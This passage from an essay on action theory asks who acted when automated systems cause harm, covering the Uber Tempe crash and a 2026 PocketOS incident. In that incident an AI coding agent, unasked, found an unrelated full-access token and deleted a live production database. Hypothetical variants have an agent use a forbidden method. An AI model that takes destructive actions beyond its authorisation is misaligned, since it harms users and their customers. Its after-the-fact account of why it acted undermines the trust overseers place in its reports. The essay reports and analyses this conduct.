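Under Davidson's rule, an event is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one description. If the office worker herself clicks "buy" on a ticket for seat 14C without noticing the seat, buying that ticket is still her action because she intended to buy a ticket.

The swerve is a part of the drive, not another description of the whole drive, and parts of an episode can have different authors or none. The woman intentionally got herself to the station and guided the set speed. The car changed lanes, in the thin sense of acting. If the software swerved to avoid the pothole, the swerve was also the car's action, though the car did not intend to approach the cyclist. If a sensor fault jerked the wheel, the swerve was nobody's action.

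The two approaches can conflict. If the booking agent pays too much for a flight the office worker told it to buy, and the purchase is her action, then under Davidson's rule she overpaid, though not intentionally. Garcia-Godinez would say the purchase isn't hers if it exceeded what she authorised. Under either approach, one can say that she didn't overpay intentionally, and a judge may need to know only that.

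The earlier tests bear on the verdicts in these ways:

| Verdict | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's own action | Her intention led to the result by a sound path; for steering, she was also ready and able to correct this feature first | Another agent did the steering, or the match was luck |
| A proxy action | She authorised this kind of act, and the other party recognised the system's role | The system can't accept a role, or it exceeded its instructions |
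| A joint action | Each represents the other's task, adjusts to it and feels committed | Only one adjusts, or one has no commitment |
| The system's own action | It chose and steered the behaviour for the sake of the outcome | The outcome was a side effect or a malfunction |
| A larger system's action | The pair has settled roles, and treating it as one agent predicts its behaviour | The result depends on chance interventions by one party |
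| No one's action | No person or system intended or guided it | Someone did it intentionally under another description |

Tracking supports several of these verdicts at once. If the booking changes when the office worker's plans change, the result is less likely to be luck, but she may have guided the agent or only instructed it well. If tracking fails, the result is less likely to be the supervisor's action, but it still can be, as with the heater on a timer. Tracing identifies someone who can answer for the system, which is compatible with all six verdicts.

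### How people assign cause and blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five online experiments on how laypeople judge these cases, with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on causation and blame, among other things.

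In the first experiment, the user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack the accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen what:

| Who chose the goal and the means | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
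| The user chose the goal, the AI the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants shifted their ratings sharply towards the AI once it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference to the causal ratings. This roughly matches the distinction between an instrument and a system that acts on its own, though participants still gave the user nearly half the scale when the AI had chosen both the means and the goal.

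The third experiment swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts, the person's causal rating was above 90 and the AI's was below 30. When the AI also specified the hacking, the person who carried it out still received the higher rating, whereas in the original version with full instructions, the human who gave the orders did. So participants didn't simply give the higher rating to whoever was closest to the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as less free to refuse than a human.

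Other changes to the story affected the user's rating even when the user's instruction stayed the same. The rating fell when the story added a negligent developer, or when it described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had chosen only the goal, the two-component description lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 25 and the blame rating from 50 to 28. The difference is large, although some of it may come from the participants, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately.

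These ratings can't show whose action the hacking was. Participants judged causation and blame, and a person can cause a harm, or deserve blame for it, without having done it herself. The stories also told participants who had chosen the means, which a judge often has to find out. A user who gives the same instruction does the same thing whether the software has one component or two.

The results are more useful for predicting how a jury might react. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. A lawyer defending the user might therefore benefit from describing the software's components in detail, even if the description adds no evidence about what the user did.

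## Two incidents judged step by step

After a real incident, a judge has to work out who chose what, using logs, video and the accounts of people who may have something to lose. This section applies the tests to two well-documented cases: a fatal crash in 2018 and the deletion of a company's database in 2026.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated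 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown object that will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
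| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer round it, and holds back from braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because Vasquez has taken the wheel | Starts to steer left |

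The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

Uber had also limited what the software could do in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software first waited one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It did not alert her when that second began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact.

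The record of who controlled what is fairly clear. Uber chose the route, an 18-kilometre loop. Vasquez had last switched the automation on about 19 minutes before the crash, and from then on the software steered and set the speed. She could see the road and could take over at once by steering, braking or accelerating. Uber's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency.

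Instead, in the last three minutes she looked down 23 times towards where she had put her phone, which streamed a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show she had not.

### The four tests applied to the crash

Vasquez and Uber intended the car to drive the test route, and until the crash it did so by an acceptable causal path. Both can therefore say that they sent it round the loop. But nobody intended the collision, so it cannot be a case of an intended result brought about in the wrong way. It is more useful to ask whether the car's course during the last six seconds was something Vasquez was doing.

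The software made the first corrections to lane position and ordinary changes of speed, so Vasquez had standby control of these at most. But Uber had designed the car to leave hard braking to her first. If she had been watching the road and had judged that the car could safely carry on, she would have been in the position of Frankfurt's coasting driver, and it would have been fair to say she was guiding the car past Herzberg.

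Vasquez was not watching, so she fails the readiness test for those seconds. According to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*, she told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". A few nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly along the road could see a stand-in pedestrian from 194 metres away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, while Vasquez left herself about one second.

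Judges could differ about the rest of the trip. Vasquez spent 34% of her driving time looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road during her first loop. Nothing happened that time, but she was no readier to intervene than before the crash. One judge might find that she had standby control whenever she looked up, while another might say that a person following a television show isn't ready even then. She took over within three seconds when the car warned her earlier in the trip that it was about to disengage, which is some evidence for the first view. However, the car alerted her only a fifth of a second before the crash.

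The car also failed the tracking condition. Its speed fell from 72 to 65 km/h over four of the last seconds because it was slowing for a right turn it had already planned, and it would have slowed in much the same way if Herzberg had not been there. It briefly planned to steer round her, but that plan no longer worked by the time it recognised that she was in its path. The one-second delay served a human reason, Uber's wish to avoid violent braking at false alarms, but that reason mattered far less than not hitting someone.

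The car and its operator together did not respond to Herzberg, and Uber had good reason to expect such lapses because people are poor at watching for rare failures. A defender of the design could say that the relevant system includes the operator, and that the car and an attentive operator would have responded. The combination may have worked that way on other nights.

Vasquez probably meets the tracing condition. She had practiced with pedestrian dummies in training, she had completed this route 73 times with the automation on, and Uber had told its operators not to use phones. A judge might still want to know whether she understood that the car would delay its braking.

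Some of Uber's managers probably qualify too. In autumn 2017 they had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but the managers rarely checked the video, even though their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It is less clear whether anyone at Uber had connected these facts with the limits on braking. The company had no dedicated safety manager. A judge who requires actual understanding might therefore find that no manager met the condition, while one who accepts "in a position to understand" could find several who did.

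### Who drove and who was responsible

In the last six seconds before the collision, the software was steering and setting the speed. Vasquez was neither correcting it nor ready to, so she wasn't driving. If software like this can act in the thin sense, the car was driving and hit Herzberg unintentionally; otherwise, the collision was no one's action.

Having a legal duty to control a car is not the same as controlling it, and people often break such duties by failing to exercise control. Vasquez could therefore have been legally the driver, since she sat behind the wheel and Arizona law requires drivers to take due care, without controlling the car. The NTSB can consistently describe the car as "controlled by" the automated system and give Vasquez's failure to monitor it as the probable cause of the crash.

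Prosecutors first charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. ABC15 adds that, under the agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed the probation. The plea settled her criminal liability without a trial, so no court had to decide whether she had been driving.

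It is fair to hold her responsible, because she could have looked up at almost any moment. She had also chosen earlier to take the car onto public roads with the show already playing, but a judge hardly needs to trace her responsibility back to that choice.

Uber also deserves considerable blame. It had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and slowed to under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse, but the difference from the actual crash is too large to ignore.

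The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's light supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign blame when it lists these factors, and US law bars its reports from evidence in civil claims for damages.

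### The deletion at PocketOS

Supervised AI agents working on computers can cause serious damage much faster than a car can. In September 2026 a developer said one had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but TechRadar's article *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on a Reddit post that is no longer online. A case from April is better documented, because both the user and the hosting company published accounts of it.

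PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The company was using Cursor, a programming tool with an AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder described the incident in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the hosting company Railway replied on its blog (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

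The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. This required an access token, a code that lets a program issue commands to an account, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

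The volume held the company's live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups seemed to be gone too. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the data two days later, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

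Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody asked the agent to delete anything. It is slightly less clear whether the agent broke an explicit rule. The rule it later quoted bans destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. The rule's purpose is obvious, but it could be read literally as not covering the request to Railway, which was not a command in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. An employee who relied on that reading as a defence would get little sympathy.

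When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises skepticism, because chatbots' reports about themselves can be unreliable. The explanation is plausible, but the agent gave it afterwards, when asked, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. The session log is better evidence, and Crane later went through it on screen for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*.

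### The four tests applied to the deletion

PocketOS set the task, and the agent made the diagnosis and chose the remedy, the token and the command. Crane wanted a staging task done and never intended the deletion. As in Tempe, nothing in the causal path suggests that the supervisor intended the harm.

Crane was watching the agent at the time but could do nothing, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*. He probably could not have used the nine seconds to intervene, because the agent had already sent the request and stopping the agent would not have stopped Railway. His opportunity came earlier, when the agent started looking for a token in unrelated files. He had a fair chance to stop the search if it took two minutes and he was reading along, but not if it took a few seconds. The times in the session log would help a judge decide.

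The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* is less sympathetic. It argues that Cursor would have asked a human to approve each action and that the PocketOS team had turned such protections off. This would matter a great deal if true, but it seems to be an inference. Crane's post does not give the company's approval settings, and the approval the article describes applies to tools that connect Cursor to outside services, whereas this agent sent its request straight to Railway.

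Whatever the settings were, Crane did not guide the deletion, since he would have stopped it if he could.

The agent tracked neither the facts nor the reasons. It did not find out that the volume held live data. Even if the volume had been a staging one, deleting it without asking would have ignored the reasons behind the rules. Those rules were only text the agent was supposed to follow, and as Jarmak points out, a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. A single run can't show how often the agent would have ignored the rules, but repeated runs with and without them could.

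The two accounts conflict on tracing. Crane says PocketOS did not know the token could delete anything, and that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process did not make it obvious which one to choose. If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS was in a better position to understand the risk than Crane suggests. They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed Railway kept them only on the deleted volume, while Abdelwahab says the company also stored copies elsewhere, which the recovery of the data supports.

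Railway's engineers knew what the token could do but presumably did not know that an agent could find it. PocketOS could have discovered both facts. A lenient judge would therefore say that Crane met the condition, because he knew that he had given an agent access to his company's files and would have to answer to its customers. A strict judge might say that nobody met it, because nobody actually understood the danger.

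The best verdict is that the agent deleted the volume, in the thin sense of acting. It seems to have chosen the deletion to fix the mismatch, and would presumably have left the volume alone if the mismatch had resolved itself. Nothing suggests that losing the bookings served any purpose it had, so the deletion was intentional but the loss of the bookings was not. A judge who thinks software can't act will say the deletion was no one's action.

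Railway's system treated the request as PocketOS's own because it came with a valid token. That doesn't make it a proxy action, because the token gave access to the account, not PocketOS's permission for the request. Crane may still be accountable to his customers, as may Railway and Cursor.

### Four variations on the deletion

Suppose a developer in Crane's position uses the same agent with the same rules, but one feature of the case changes at a time. The table shows the results alongside those for the two real incidents.

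| Case | Causal path | Ready to intervene? | Tracking | Tracing | Whose action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, last six seconds | Nobody intended the collision | No | Failed | Met on a lenient reading | The car's in a thin sense, or no one's |
| PocketOS | Nobody asked for the deletion | Not effectively | Failed | Met on a lenient reading | The agent's in a thin sense, or no one's |
| She approves each step with understanding | Sound | Yes | The agent follows her decision | Met | Hers |
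| She approves without reading | Sound only as far as the approval | Able, but not attentive | Failed | Met on a lenient reading | The approval is hers, the choice to delete is the agent's |
| She sets the goal and inspects afterwards | She never asked for the deletion | Only if she can still cancel it | Failed | Met on a lenient reading | The agent's, unless she lets a pending deletion go ahead |
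| She gets the result she wanted by a forbidden route | Sound for the result, not for the means | Not effectively | Follows her goal but not her ban | Met on a lenient reading | The result is hers, the deletion is the agent's |

**She approves each step with understanding.** The agent stops before sending the request and explains that the volume holds live data. She approves because she wrongly believes she has a recent copy elsewhere. The deletion is her action because she intended it, the agent carried it out as she decided, and she could have stopped it by refusing. Her mistake about the copy makes only the loss of the bookings unintentional. It doesn't matter that the agent suggested the deletion, since people often act on other people's suggestions.

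Judges could differ over how much she has to understand. Reading the real request carefully would not have been enough, because it identified the volume only by a string of characters and didn't show that it held the company's live data. If she had approved the request thinking it was for a staging volume, she would have intended to delete the volume but not the live data.

**She approves without reading.** The agent shows her the same explanation, and she clicks "approve" out of habit, as most of Anthropic's testers did when a dangerous command appeared. She has approved something, unlike a supervisor whose finger twitches, but she would have clicked whatever the message said. Her approval therefore doesn't show that she wanted this step rather than another, and the choice to delete was still the agent's.

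A judge who follows Davidson closely might go further. If her click and the deletion are one event under two descriptions, and she clicked intentionally, then she deleted the database, though not intentionally. Another judge might say that she only let the agent delete it. Both judges can still agree that she is much more responsible than in the original case, because she had a clear warning, unlimited time and a button that worked.

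**She sets the goal and inspects afterwards.** She gives the agent its task on Friday afternoon, goes home and reads the log on Saturday. The verdict on the deletion stays the same, because watching would have given her little effective control. After reading the log, she can guide the agent's next task, for example by removing the token, but not the one it has finished.

Railway has since made a change that could alter this. According to Abdelwahab, deletions through its programming interface now take effect after 48 hours, as they already did on its dashboard. Suppose she reads on Saturday that the volume will be deleted on Sunday, decides that she doesn't need it and leaves it alone. She knows what is happening, is content with it and is the only one who would stop it. That puts her in the coasting driver's position, so there is a good case that the loss of the data is her action, even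 though the agent requested the deletion.

The data still exists on Saturday, so this differs from refunding a ticket, which undoes a completed purchase. Some judges would still compare her to the bystander at the drowning, who let something happen without doing it. If she doesn't open the log until Monday, the delay makes no difference.

**The agent gets the result she wanted by a method she prohibited.** She tells it to fix the mismatch without deleting anything. It deletes a volume that in fact contains only test data and creates a new one with the right login details, which fixes the mismatch.

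Shaffer's rule, under which a person must also bring about the means intentionally, implies that the developer didn't fix the mismatch intentionally. Keil's objection that plans leave out most of the detail has less force here, because her plan explicitly excluded this means. Even so, the rule seems too strict. If a son orders flowers for his mother and the florist steals them, the son has still sent her flowers, and he would have done so even if he had told the florist not to steal. Likewise, the developer got the mismatch fixed, but she did not delete the volume. Someone who treats the agent as her proxy would deny that she got the mismatch fixed, because the agent exceeded the authority she gave it.

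Because the task succeeded, she may never read the log and see what the agent did. Yet the agent may have acted exactly as it did at PocketOS, deleting a volume without permission and without checking its contents. It failed to track her reasons in the same way, and only luck kept her data safe.
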